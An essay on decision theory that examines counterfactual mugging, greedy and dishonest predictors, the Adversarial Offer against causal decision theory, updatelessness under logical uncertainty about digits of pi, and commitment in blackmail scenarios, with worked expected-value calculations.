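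These are good reasons to prefer an indifferent predictor, but they all concern what a greedy one might do to the probabilities or the payoffs. A commenter on *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes to Yudkowsky the rule that you should give in to bribes but not to extortion, because giving in encourages more of each. This rule doesn't depend on indifference, since a briber wants something from you just as an extortionist does. To find out whether greed matters in itself, we need a mugger who is greedy but honest.

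### A mugger who needs to make a profit

Suppose the mugger predicts as well as Omega and always keeps her word, but wants to make as much money as she can. On Nesov's terms, she and a payer would fare as follows:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Mugger | −$10,000 | $100 | −$4,950 |

She would lose an average of $4,950 on every payer and make nothing from refusers, so she would never offer these terms. If h is again the chance of heads, R the reward and c the price, her average profit from a payer is

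(1 − h) × c − h × R

Money only passes between the mugger and the payer, so the payer's average gain is the same expression with the sign reversed. The mugger profits only if h is below c / (R + c), which is exactly when paying is the worse policy. With a fair coin, she must ask for more on tails than she would give on heads. If she asks for $100 and would have given $90, she makes $5 from each payer on average. She could also look for a coin that favours tails.

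A risk-neutral agent, one who values every dollar equally, will refuse any such terms. It can tell from the probabilities and payoffs that paying is a bad policy, so it doesn't need to know that the mugger is greedy or have a principle about greedy people.

Predictions may also cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and then choose her best response. If our mugger spends $20 per payer on predictions, she profits only if payers lose more than $20 each on average. The same paper assumes that the simulating player never carries out a threat that would leave her worse off. A greedy mugger who reasoned like this would not keep an expensive promise either, because once the coin has landed heads, giving you money gains her nothing. So she can make her offer only if something binds her to it, and here we have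 assumed that she keeps her word.

The calculation also assumes that refusers lose nothing. A predictor who punishes refusal can profit from people who are right to pay her. When everyone had to play the punishment game, payers lost an average of $50 to the predictor, but paying was still better because refusing cost $5,000. A greedy predictor who only offers rewards can't profit this way, so she has to find terms that benefit both her and the agent.

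### Terms that suit both sides

Insurers do this all the time. Suppose you own $150,000, including a house worth $100,000 that has a 1% chance of burning down this year. An insurer who charges you $1,200 pays out $1,000 on average and keeps $200. You may still want the insurance, because a dollar is worth much more to you after you lose your house. If every doubling of your wealth is worth the same to you, you should be willing to pay up to about $1,639.

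A greedy mugger could sell you the same protection after the event. At the end of the year, she visits people whose houses are still standing and asks each of them for $1,200. If your house had burned down, she would have given you $100,000, provided she predicted that you would pay if it didn't. Her average profit from each payer is

0.99 × $1,200 − 0.01 × $100,000 = $188

Before the year begins, the policy of paying is as good for you as having $148,812 for certain, while the policy of refusing is as good as having $148,361. An updateless agent therefore pays, even though its house is safe and the mugger is making a profit. CDT and EDT agents already know there was no fire, so they refuse, as they refuse Omega. Ordinary insurers avoid such refusals by collecting premiums in advance.

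The mugger can also offer goods instead of money. Suppose she has a medicine that costs her $50 to make and is worth $300 to you. She gives it to payers on heads and asks for $100 on tails. With a fair coin, a payer gains $100 on average and she gains $25. As in ordinary trade, each side gives up something that the other values more. The difference is that a coin decides which side gives, and a prediction replaces the contract.

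You and the mugger might also disagree about the odds, though not in Nesov's version, where the coin is fair. Suppose she uses tomorrow's weather instead, with a reward of $150 if it rains and a price of $100 if it stays dry. If you think the chance of rain is 50% and she thinks it is 30%, you each expect to gain $25. But if her estimate is right, a payer loses an average of $25. If a good forecaster is willing to bet against you, that is evidence that you have the odds wrong. An updateless agent can allow for this by choosing a policy of refusing such bets from people who probably know more than it does.

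### Holding out for a better price

Even when a greedy mugger's terms would benefit you, it may be worth refusing them to get a lower price. Suppose the mugger with the medicine can predict the highest price you would accept. If you would pay anything up to $299, she will ask for $299, and you will gain 50 cents on average. If you would refuse anything above $60, she will ask for $60, since she would rather make $5 on average than nothing, and you will gain $120 on average.

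Macé, a commenter on LessWrong, suggests reading problems with perfect predictors as games in which the decision-maker moves first and the predictor sees the move and responds as best she can. Economists call the two the Stackelberg leader and follower. On this reading, your policy is the first move, so you can choose it partly to influence the price she asks. If the predictor is indifferent and her price is fixed, you have no reason to hold out for a lower one.

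But whoever can commit first has the advantage. If the mugger has already committed to charging at least $200, an agent who refuses to pay more than $60 gets no medicine. The agent should then be willing to pay $200, which still gains $50 on average. So an agent should pay a greedy mugger whose terms are good, unless a policy of refusing those terms would have led to better ones.

### A mugger who lies

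In real life, you would also have to judge whether the mugger is telling the truth. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* signed himself Omega, announced that the coin had landed tails and asked every reader for $100. Another commenter replied that he hadn't given them a good enough reason to believe him.

A liar can skip the coin flip, tell everyone that the coin landed tails, and take $100 from each person who pays. If you can't tell liars from honest muggers, a policy of paying gains you an average of $4,950 for each honest mugger you meet and loses you $100 for each liar. Paying is therefore better if you meet fewer than 49.5 liars for every honest mugger.

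Anyone can tell Nesov's story for free, but keeping its promise costs $4,950 per payer on average, so a stranger who wants money and tells you this story is almost certainly lying. She also has a reason to look for people who are known to pay, so a reputation for paying would attract more liars. It therefore makes sense to keep your $100. This doesn't conflict with paying Omega, because the problem stipulates that Omega is honest.

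Wanting money doesn't always make a mugger less believable. The one who sells insurance makes $188 from each payer even if she keeps every promise, so she has an obvious reason to make the offer and doesn't need to cheat. Nesov's terms are harder to believe because a mugger who wanted money would lose it by honoring them.

### The Adversarial Offer

A greedy predictor can also profit from honest terms if her customers calculate their chances differently. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a seller who profits this way from people who follow CDT. In the paper's Adversarial Offer, two boxes cost $1 each, and a risk-neutral buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. He knows this, and they both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. He has no source of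 randomness that she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys, it has only a 25% chance of containing the money. His average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and the seller gains the 25 cents he loses. Buying neither box costs him nothing, so abstaining is the better policy, and agents who follow EDT or FDT abstain.

A CDT buyer reasons that the seller has already either filled each box or left it empty. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of being full. He expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he treats his choice as evidence and agrees with the seller that the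 box is probably empty.

So the buyer and seller disagree about the odds, as you and the mugger did about the rain, but this buyer can foresee that he will come to agree with the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer exploit this by adding an earlier offer. On Sunday the seller makes her prediction, and on Monday she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she will not offer him the boxes on Tuesday. He expects that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by turning down both offers.

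The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time either. As long as she predicts which box a CDT buyer will take more accurately than chance, she can adjust the prize to make a profit. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer then thinks that at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, but the one he buys is worth about 95 cents on average.

### Full boxes for people who won't buy

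A defender of CDT can object that abstainers turn down boxes worth more than their price. If the seller recognises 75% of abstainers and divides her mistakes evenly between the boxes, each box offered to an abstainer has an 87.5% chance of containing $3. It is therefore worth about $2.63 on average and costs $1.

But the boxes are this likely to be full only for people who won't buy one. For someone who would, the chance that the chosen box is full is 25%. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, but this seller gives abstainers nothing. Abstainers leave with the money they brought, and CDT buyers could do the same, but they choose an option that loses money on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes their case a more serious problem for CDT than Newcomb's problem, and they point out that such losses give other people an incentive to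 put CDT agents in that position.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks you should stay undecided rather than settle on buying a box or abstaining. On the version of CDT he prefers, an act has to look best at the time you choose it. Settling on any option makes another look better, because if you settle on one box, you will expect the other to be full, and if you settle on neither, you will expect both to be full. If the seller can't foresee how your indecision will end, you will make a profit on average. If she can, he finds no stable choice, though abstaining still seems to him better than buying. His advice helps buyers who can be unpredictable, but not a computer program whose code the seller has read, which is one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples.

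The buyer might instead dislike risk. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) argues that in similar cases by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, CDT recommends the risky option only to a risk-neutral agent. In the Adversarial Offer, a CDT buyer who thinks a box is equally likely to be full or empty sees an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. He will decline only if losing $1 matters more to him than gaining $2. He would have to be unusually risk-averse to feel that way about such small stakes, and he would also decline the same bet on a fair coin, even though that bet would earn him 50 cents on average.

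Choosing a policy in advance doesn't fully protect the agent either. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This agent turns down the 20-cent offer, because refusing both offers is certain to be better than paying. But when the boxes are the only offer, it makes just one decision and still buys a box, because it treats the prediction as fixed. It would abstain only if it took account of how its policy affects the prediction.

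### Indifferent predictors who single out payers

The seller makes the offer because she wants the buyer's money, but the buyer would lose just as much if whoever filled the boxes had no interest in the sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a version in which an outside predictor fills the boxes by the same rule and gives them to the seller, who never looks inside. They add this to ensure that she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does. Even if the outside predictor doesn't care who buys what, the CDT buyer still loses 25 cents on average.

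An indifferent predictor can choose its victims as carefully as a blackmailer does. In MacAskill's Bomb, the predictor is long dead and has no stated motive, but she put a bomb in Left only for people she expected to spend $100 on Right. The case for refusing to spend it is therefore the same as with a blackmailer. Classifying her as a Nature player doesn't change this, because a Nature player's single strategy can be a rule that treats payers and refusers differently.

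Indifference is therefore not enough to justify paying, and the insurance mugger shows that it isn't necessary. A more general problem with using it as the test is that Macé's reading treats a predictor as a player who makes her best response, and we can always invent preferences that make a predictor's behaviour a best response. Omega could be a rich eccentric who enjoys rewarding payers so much that she doesn't mind losing $4,950 on each of them. She would offer the same terms to the same people as an Omega with no preferences, so your policies would have the same values. But if you paid only indifferent predictors, you would have to refuse the eccentric and pay the Omega with no preferences.

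A defender of the test could answer that we normally learn about motives before we learn about probabilities. That is a good reason to ask what a predictor wants. In the punishment game, for example, you may not know how the predictor chooses her players. If she is greedy and good at recognising refusers, she will probably leave them out because they earn her nothing, so you should be a refuser. But if you then learn that she picks names from a phone book, you should be a payer, even though she is just as greedy.

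## A coin chosen by the predictor

A mugger who picks names from a phone book can still cheat by choosing the coin. Suppose she replaces Nesov's coin with a mathematical fact. She tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, she would have given you $10,000, provided she predicted you would pay if it were even. She predicts as well as Omega and never lies.

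You probably had no idea whether that digit was odd or even, so the two seem to have been equally likely, and the fair-coin formula makes paying worth $4,950. But the 10,001st digit is 5, and she could have used that one instead. If she knew both digits, it matters why she picked the one that costs you money.

### The share of winning digits

About half the digits of pi are odd, but the digits a mugger picks could all be even. Let s be the share of her chosen digits that fall on the winning side. A payer then gets an average of

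s × $10,000 − (1 − s) × $100

and a refuser gets nothing. Here s takes the place of the chance of heads, so paying is better only if s is above about 1%.

| How she chooses the digit | s | Payer's average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | $4,950 |
| Looks at two random digits and uses an even one if she can | 25% | $2,425 |
| At random one time in fifty, otherwise an even one | 1% | $1 |
| Always an even one | 0% | −$100 |

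The mugger might also treat payers and refusers differently. If she gives even digits to payers and odd ones to refusers, half of all her digits could be odd even though no payer wins. So s should be the share you would face as a payer, because a refuser gets nothing from either kind of digit.

She can do all this without breaking a promise, because she can have a firm rule of paying $10,000 on odd digits and never choose one. If you can't tell such muggers from those who choose at random, paying is the better policy when you meet fewer than 49.5 of them for every fair one. The same limit applies to outright liars.

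You might object that she lied, because if the 10,000th digit had been odd, she would have used a different one and given you nothing. Whether her promise is true depends on whether we imagine her still choosing the 10,000th digit if it were odd. *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* warns about a similar problem. Its agent can read Omega's source code, but can't tell from the code alone that Omega would be playing the same game if the arithmetic had come out differently. If the agent wouldn't be playing in that case, it probably shouldn't pay.

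### Tossing many coins

A mugger can do the same thing with ordinary coins. She tosses several in private, picks one that landed tails if there is one, and plays Nesov's game with it. She has to use a winning coin only if they all land heads, so with n fair coins

s = 1 / 2ⁿ

With six coins, s is 1/64 and a payer still gains about $58 on average, but with seven, s is 1/128 and a payer loses about $21. Every coin is fair, so you would find nothing wrong by examining the one she shows you.

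A mugger who reports only the losing coins isn't necessarily cheating, though. Suppose she tosses a hundred coins, sends $10,000 to your bank for each heads, and visits you only to collect $100 for each tails. You hear only about losses, but s is one half, and a payer gains $495,000 on average. The mugger to refuse is one who discards the winning coins. Her visits would look the same, so you would have to check your bank account to tell the two apart.

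### Making the choice fair

Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post about muggings of this kind, disagree about whether an agent can ignore how Omega works. One argues that it can if Omega uses a physical coin, because Omega's wishes can't affect the toss. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead, its wishes could determine which digit it picks. To fix this, he suggests that Omega toss a coin to decide whether odd or even digits win. Then s is one half even if Omega knows every digit of pi, as long as Omega can't change the digit after the toss.

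Another commenter tested this with an odder rule. Suppose Omega rewards you if the ten-billionth digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and it chose those numbers because people have ten fingers. The first commenter answered that if he could verify this explanation, he would assign the reward a probability of 0.3, even if Omega had used the tenth digit, which he could easily look up. At Nesov's stakes, paying would then have an expected value of $2,930. He added that nobody can pump money out of an agent that insists on verifying the choice.

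You could also choose the position yourself, by naming a number before the mugger tells you what it is for. She then can't look for a digit that suits her unless she can predict your number.

Even without any cheating, one half can be the wrong probability. In *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega uses the first digit of a tower of five 2s, 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), which is a number with 19,729 digits. The agent knows that it begins with a 2. Omega asks for $10 if the first digit is even, and if it is odd pays $9 to an agent it predicts would have paid. With equal chances, a payer would lose an average of 50 cents. But large numbers of this sort begin with small digits more often than with large ones, a regularity called Benford's law, and it gives an even first digit a probability of only 39.11%. Paying is then worth

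0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 = $1.57

This calculation assumes that Omega was always going to use something like a tower of exponents. A commenter on the post suggests asking why Omega used this number and what else it might have used. If Omega might have picked a random digit of pi instead, the agent should give some weight to even odds. With these stakes, the agent should refuse if it thinks the chance of a random digit of pi was more than about 76%.

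Another commenter describes the ordinary problem as two worlds. In one the agent decides whether to pay, and in the other the predictor decides whether to reward it. The commenter stipulates that the agent cares about both worlds equally. The post's author replies that this is fine if the problem specifies equal weights, but that otherwise we don't know where they come from. The tower of 2s is meant to show that equal weights are sometimes wrong. For a mugger who chooses her digits, the weights should be s and 1 − s.

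### When is the digit still open?

If an updateless agent has to go back to an earlier state of knowledge, how much arithmetic should it forget? Most people have never been uncertain whether 2 + 2 is 4, and anyone with a computer can find the 10,000th digit of pi almost at once.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for forgetting a lot. An AI system has to write a program that will later face the mugging. The system can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the system assigns equal probability to odd and even, it should write a program that pays, even though a losing digit will be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

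*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the same conflict between a "smart" agent, which can calculate the digit and refuses to pay, and the "stupid" agent that designed it.

The argument depends on the designer giving equal odds to an even and an odd digit. If the system knows that the mugger will use only even digits, it should write a program that refuses. It doesn't need to know any digits of pi to conclude that her digit will be even. "The 10,000th digit" and "the digit she chose" may be the same digit, but the system can be certain that the second is even while being unsure about the first.

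Some people doubt that an agent's state of knowledge before a calculation should count in the same way as its state of knowledge before a coin toss. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that observing a coin tells an agent which of several possible worlds it is in, while calculating a digit changes what it thinks all of them contain. He tentatively concludes that the agent shouldn't pay. Another commenter imagines a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing what is in the safe feels exactly like not knowing the answer. This example shows that the two kinds of ignorance can affect a bet in the same way, although only the safe's contents, not the answer, could have been different.

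The workshop notes propose an algorithm that remains uncertain about the digit for some purposes. The agent gives weight to several mathematical theories, including some that are inconsistent because they contain a false statement about a digit. For each program it could run, it samples proofs from these theories about how much the program would earn. It then runs the program with the highest average. In the mugging, it runs a program that pays. If somebody offers it a plain bet on the digit, the best program calculates the digit first and bets accordingly. The agent can therefore learn the digit, as long as what it learns doesn't change its answer to the mugger.

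*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a simpler approach. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy, which fixes how the agent will use the inductor's later results. This amounts to choosing an early state of knowledge and keeping to it, and the post expresses doubt that the method offers the insight we would want from a real solution. Somebody still has to decide how long the first run should be, and if it is too short, the agent may misjudge the mugger as well as the digit.

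Other versions of updateless reasoning treat the digit as settled. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to make functional decision theory precise by having an agent forget any fact that depends on its decision. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. Whether she reaches town depends on whether she would pay, so she forgets that she is already there and pays. An agent facing the mugger remembers the digit's parity, because it doesn't depend on whether she would pay, and so she refuses. According to the post, she would pay only if we separately gave her a commitment to ignore what she has learned about mathematics.

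### A clue that stays the same

An agent that reasons as if it knew nothing about how the mugger chooses digits might give the digit even odds and pay her every time, even if she picks only losing digits. To avoid this, it has to use what it knows about how she chooses while ignoring what it knows about the digit itself.

A small example shows when an agent may do this. The first of two bits is a clue, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. A predictor asks you for $1 if the second bit is 0. If the second bit is 1, the predictor gives you $2, provided you would have paid on a 0. You can look at the clue before you decide on a policy.

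If you always pay, you earn an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If you pay only when the clue is 1, you earn

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

When the clue is 0, paying would lose you 25 cents on average, so you do better by refusing.

This works only if the predictor keeps the clue fixed. When the second bit is 1, she has to imagine what you would have done if it had been 0, and she might imagine the clue being 0 as well. The next table compares the policies under the two kinds of prediction.

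| Policy | She keeps the real clue | She always imagines a clue of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only when the clue is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only when the clue is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If she always imagines a clue of 0, she never checks what you would do with a clue of 1, so you can safely refuse when you see a 1. But you have to pay when you see a 0, even though that clue means you are probably losing. You therefore need to choose a policy for both clues before you see either.

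We can state the rule more generally. Let x be a clue that the predictor keeps fixed, and let V(π | x) be the value of following policy π given that clue. Then

average over x of [max V(π | x)] ≥ max [average over x of V(π | x)]

On the left side, you can choose a different policy for each clue, while on the right side you must use one policy for all of them. The left side can't be smaller because you can choose the same policy for every clue. So an updateless agent should learn everything it can about facts that the predictor keeps fixed before choosing its policy for the rest.

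How a mugger chooses her digits is usually a clue of this kind. When a fair mugger has picked a winning digit and predicts what you would do on a losing one, she imagines you dealing with a fair mugger. You can therefore refuse muggers who pick only losing digits without giving up any rewards from her. But if she instead predicted whether you would pay any mugger who named a losing digit, fair or not, your refusal to pay a cheat could cost you her $10,000 reward.

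### Simulating you with false arithmetic

The parity of the digit can't be a fixed clue, because the predictor has to vary it. If a coin landed heads, she can simply tell a simulation of you that it landed tails. But suppose she has picked the 10,001st digit of pi, which is 5, and wants to know what you would do if it were even. If she tells the simulation that the digit is even, it can calculate the digit, find that it is odd and realise that it is a simulation.

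An agent could exploit this by paying only when the mugger is wrong about the digit. It would pay in the simulation and collect $10,000 whenever the digit was odd, but it would never pay in reality when the digit was even. If half the digits were odd, it would earn an average of $5,000, which is $50 more than an agent that always pays. To stop this, the predictor has to falsify the simulation's arithmetic as well, so that the simulated agent calculates an even digit.

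Some decision theorists doubt that agents should ignore what they learn about mathematics, and they object that nobody has a clean way to do this. You could calculate the digit by several methods, estimate it by sampling, or use a program that checks itself for tampering. If the predictor changes one result, that result may conflict with the others. To keep the lie consistent, she has to falsify everything connected with the digit, and everything connected with that, until very little of mathematics is unchanged.

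If the predictor changes only the most obvious calculations, her prediction will depend on how you calculate. Suppose two agents pay only if they believe the digit is odd. One calculates it in the usual way, and the other uses an obscure method that the predictor overlooks. When the digit is odd, she simulates both agents with an even one. The first then believes the digit is even and refuses, while the second still believes it is odd and pays. Only the second gets the reward, although both follow the same rule and would do the same thing in every real situation. That difference in reward makes the problem unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

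The objectors also complain that such a predictor is tampering with your prior, the probabilities you started with. She could just as well simulate a version of you who is sure the moon is about to hit the Earth, and reward you according to what that version does. You can't be expected to have a policy that works well for a version of you whose beliefs she has rewritten. On this view, a mugging over a digit is mostly a contest over what the predictor's simulation will do, and doesn't show that you should care about worlds where arithmetic is different.

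The complaint is convincing against agents and predictors that try to outwit each other, but it gives you little reason to refuse. Someone who pays regardless of what she believes about the digit will also pay in the simulation, whichever calculations the predictor changes. If s is one half, she earns $4,950 on average, only $50 less than an agent that recognizes every simulation. The unfairness mainly affects agents whose answer depends on the digit.

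### A digit that nobody can calculate yet

A reply to the objectors describes a mugging in which the predictor doesn't falsify anything. Everyone starts with 10⁵ steps of computation, too few to learn anything about the parity of the ten-billionth digit of pi, and later has 10¹⁰⁰, enough to calculate it. An odd digit is the losing outcome.

While the digit is still out of reach, Omega estimates how likely you are to pay $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd, and fixes a number p equal to that estimate. When everyone can calculate the digit, one of two things happens:

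- If it is even, Omega tosses a weighted coin that lands heads with probability p, and gives you $10 on heads.
- If it is odd, you may pay Omega $1.

When Omega makes its estimate, the digit could be odd as far as anyone knows, so Omega only has to predict what you would do if it turned out to be odd. It never has to imagine you getting the arithmetic wrong. If it predicts you perfectly, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 at that time, and refusing is worth nothing. Even if its predictions are imperfect, paying is the better policy as long as p is more than 10 percentage points higher for payers than for refusers.

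The agent that pays only when the mugger is wrong about the digit can't exploit this Omega. If the digit is odd, the agent will calculate it correctly and refuse to pay, so Omega sets p to zero.

The same condition rules out a rigged choice. A mugger who can't calculate any of the digits she might use can't pick the ones that make you lose, so she can't push s away from one half. The condition also suggests choosing a policy from the state of knowledge everybody was in when Omega fixed p. An agent that had already calculated the digit by then could adjust its policy, but here nobody had.

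However, someone who judges her options by what she now knows will keep her dollar once she has calculated the digit, just as she kept her $100 when the coin landed tails.

### Worlds where arithmetic is different

If you pay on a losing digit, you seem to be paying for the sake of a world that could never have existed. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), treats this as a serious difficulty in the LessWrong discussion under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. He thinks ignoring the result of a coin toss fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist, since the world where the coin landed heads is then as real as yours. But it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too. He notes that early versions of UDT updated on mathematical facts, and that his later attempt to change this wasn't very satisfying.

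The post argues that people can't justify functional decision theory's advice without making some claim about what is real. Its main example is an AI system that someone blackmails as soon as it is created, before it has had a chance to commit itself. According to the post, refusing makes sense only if some such claim is true, for example that other branches of reality exist or that the agent is an abstract computation rather than a particular machine.

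In reply to Dai, the author suggests that an agent can pay on a losing digit without believing in impossible worlds, as long as it admits that it might be wrong about the digit. Suppose Omega asks you for money because the twentieth digit of pi is even. You might be a version of yourself who has miscalculated, while in the real world the digit is odd and your willingness to pay earns a reward.

At Nesov's stakes, a chance of about 1% would justify paying, as it did for the possibility that you are Omega's simulation. You might put the chance that high if you knew that the predictor ran simulations with false arithmetic. But the author's suggestion then faces another commenter's objection that nobody knows how to pick out the part of a mind that calculates a particular digit and change only that. If the predictor falsifies nothing, as in the mugging with the ten-billionth digit, the only doubt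 left is whether you made an ordinary mistake. Checking your calculation a few times could easily bring the chance of a mistake below the 10% or so that would justify paying $1 for a possible $10.

Another commenter thinks this metaphysics is unnecessary. Someone with ordinary views about what exists can still hold that an act is good because it belongs to the most successful strategy. She could then pay on a losing digit because paying was the best policy when nobody could calculate the digit, without believing in a world where the digit is different. This position is consistent, but it won't persuade people who keep their money, because they don't judge acts by policies.

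## A blackmailer who threatens regardless of the prediction

The case for refusing an accurate blackmailer is that she leaves refusers alone. She could undermine that case by binding herself to threaten everyone, whatever she predicts they will do. If the mechanical blackmailer did this, payers and refusers would receive her letter equally often, so by the ratio test you should pay the $1,000. Your policy would no longer affect whether the letter comes, just as it doesn't affect how Omega's coin lands.

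The blackmailer may be less like a coin than this comparison suggests. She bound herself to threaten because she expected people to give in, whereas nobody makes Omega's coin land tails in order to collect from payers. If her forecast included you, the threat isn't strictly exogenous.

### What a blanket threat costs

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article about when threats work and how to prevent them, gives this example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

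Like any ordinary blackmailer, Alice might back down if Bob refused. Ellsberg (1968) points out in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that most threats have this weakness, and that the person making one has to make it plausible enough to work. Alice's threat doesn't have to be very plausible, because Bob stands to lose ten times what she is asking for. He should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press the button.

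Now suppose that Alice faces a whole population of Bobs. To make herself believable, she binds herself to threaten all of them and to carry out every threat that somebody refuses. If f is the share who pay, she makes an average of

f × $1,000 − (1 − f) × $500

from each person. This is a profit only if f is more than one third.

| Share who pay | Alice's average result per person |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $1,000 |
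| 50% | $250 |
| One third | $0 |
| 20% | −$200 |
| Nobody | −$500 |

If carrying out a threat costs K and the demand is c, threatening everyone is profitable only when the share who pay is above K / (K + c). The mechanical blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 whenever somebody refused and gain $1,000 whenever somebody paid, so she would need more than 99.9% of people to pay. This makes a blanket threat almost useless to her, but someone who can carry out threats for free will profit if anyone pays.

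The Bobs can raise Alice's threshold by retaliating. In the article, Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, each refusal costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and she needs more than 71% of people to pay. But a refuser whom she threatens anyway now loses $11,000.

The Bobs don't all have to refuse every time, either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *semi open thread blackmail* suggests refusing at random, just often enough to make blackmail unprofitable. If the threat costs the blackmailer x and the payment is y, the commenter's rule is to refuse with a probability above 1 − x/y, which would be one half here. That is correct if the blackmailer bears the cost even when the victim pays. Alice bears it only when someone refuses, so the Bobs would have to refuse with a probability above y / (x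 + y), or two thirds. If she threatened them anyway, each would lose about $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 they would each lose by always refusing.

So Alice can ignore her prediction about any particular Bob, but whether her plan is worth adopting still depends on how Bobs in general decide.

### One person and many

Suppose Alice threatens a million people because she expects half of them to pay. If she can't infer anything about other people's decisions from yours, a policy of refusing would have lowered her estimate by only one person in a million. She would still have threatened you, and refusing would lose you $10,000 instead of $1,000. So you should pay, just as a Scot should pay if someone threatens him because Scots tend to pay.

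The situation is different if many people share your reasoning. Suppose that 20% of people always pay, 40% always refuse, and the remaining 40%, including you, reason the same way and reach the same answer. If your group pays, 60% of people pay and Alice makes $400 per person. If it refuses, only 20% pay and she would lose $200 per person, so she never binds herself. You should refuse, because your group's answer determines whether anyone receives a threat. But if 35% of people always paid, she would make a profit even if your group refused, so you should pay.

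You would rarely know these shares, but you can still use the ratio test. Its two targeting probabilities are then the chance that Alice threatens everyone if people who reason like you pay, and the chance that she does so if they refuse. The harm is ten times the price, so refusing is better if it makes the chance of a blanket threat less than a tenth of what it would be if they paid. Suppose she would certainly threaten everyone if they pay. If she would still do so 5% of the time when they refuse, a refuser loses $500 on average and a payer loses $1,000. If she would still do so 20% of the time, a refuser loses $2,000 on average, so paying is better.

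This argument won't persuade a CDT agent, because her choice doesn't cause other people to reason as she does. Even someone who accepts the argument can't pay and rely on the rest of the group to refuse if they all reason the same way. The others will pay for the same reason she does, and Alice will make $400 per person.

Even if Alice can learn nothing about other people from a person's decision, that person may still have the ordinary reason to refuse, that somebody else is watching. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in can cost much more than the demand itself if it attracts further threats. If ten Alices each demanded $1,000, Bob would have nothing left after paying them all.

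So an engineered exogeneity should count if your policy couldn't have affected the decision to engineer it. FAWS, a commenter on the LessWrong post *The Blackmail Equation*, proposed a similar rule. FAWS said you should give in only to blackmailers who would threaten you even if you were certain to refuse, and not to those who made themselves that way because people give in to such blackmailers. Someone objected that this means giving in to any normal blackmailer. FAWS answered that most normal blackmailers don't bother with people they know won't pay.

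FAWS's rule is a good one for a group, but a lone Bob has to apply it only to his own refusal. Alice would still have bound herself if he alone had refused, so he shouldn't refuse just because she wouldn't have bound herself if everybody had refused people like her.

### Who commits first

*The Blackmail Equation* sets out a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units of utility, and if she pays, 10 units pass from her to him. The countess can only pay or not pay, but the baron can choose a tactic that depends on what she does, such as revealing the affair only if she doesn't pay. He assumes that she will learn his tactic and make her best response. Blackmail then gains him 10 units, while his other tactics gain him nothing or lose him 100, so he commits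 to blackmail and she pays.

The post says the baron has a "superior epistemic vantage". He works out how the countess will respond to each of his tactics, while she takes his tactic as a fixed fact. Two people can't have this advantage over each other at the same time. In the comments, Yudkowsky said the model shows only that a baron can blackmail a countess who reasons in this way, not that he can blackmail every countess. Another countess might decide not to pay, whatever the baron does. He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats".

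Other commenters asked what would stop the countess from committing herself to refuse. One answered that whoever commits first wins. If the baron is already bound to reveal the affair, her commitment comes too late, because he will reveal it anyway. Another said that what each of them will do already follows from how they reason, and a commitment only makes it known, so neither commits first. He asked FAWS, who would pay Omega, how the order of commitments could matter in Omega's case, since the coin had "committed" to demanding money before FAWS had committed to anything.

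FAWS replied that the order matters only because of what people learn. You win by making sure the other person learns of your commitment before he can make his own. That seems right, and it answers the question about the coin, which can't learn anything. The baron can learn that the countess will refuse, and if he does so before binding himself, he has no reason to threaten her.

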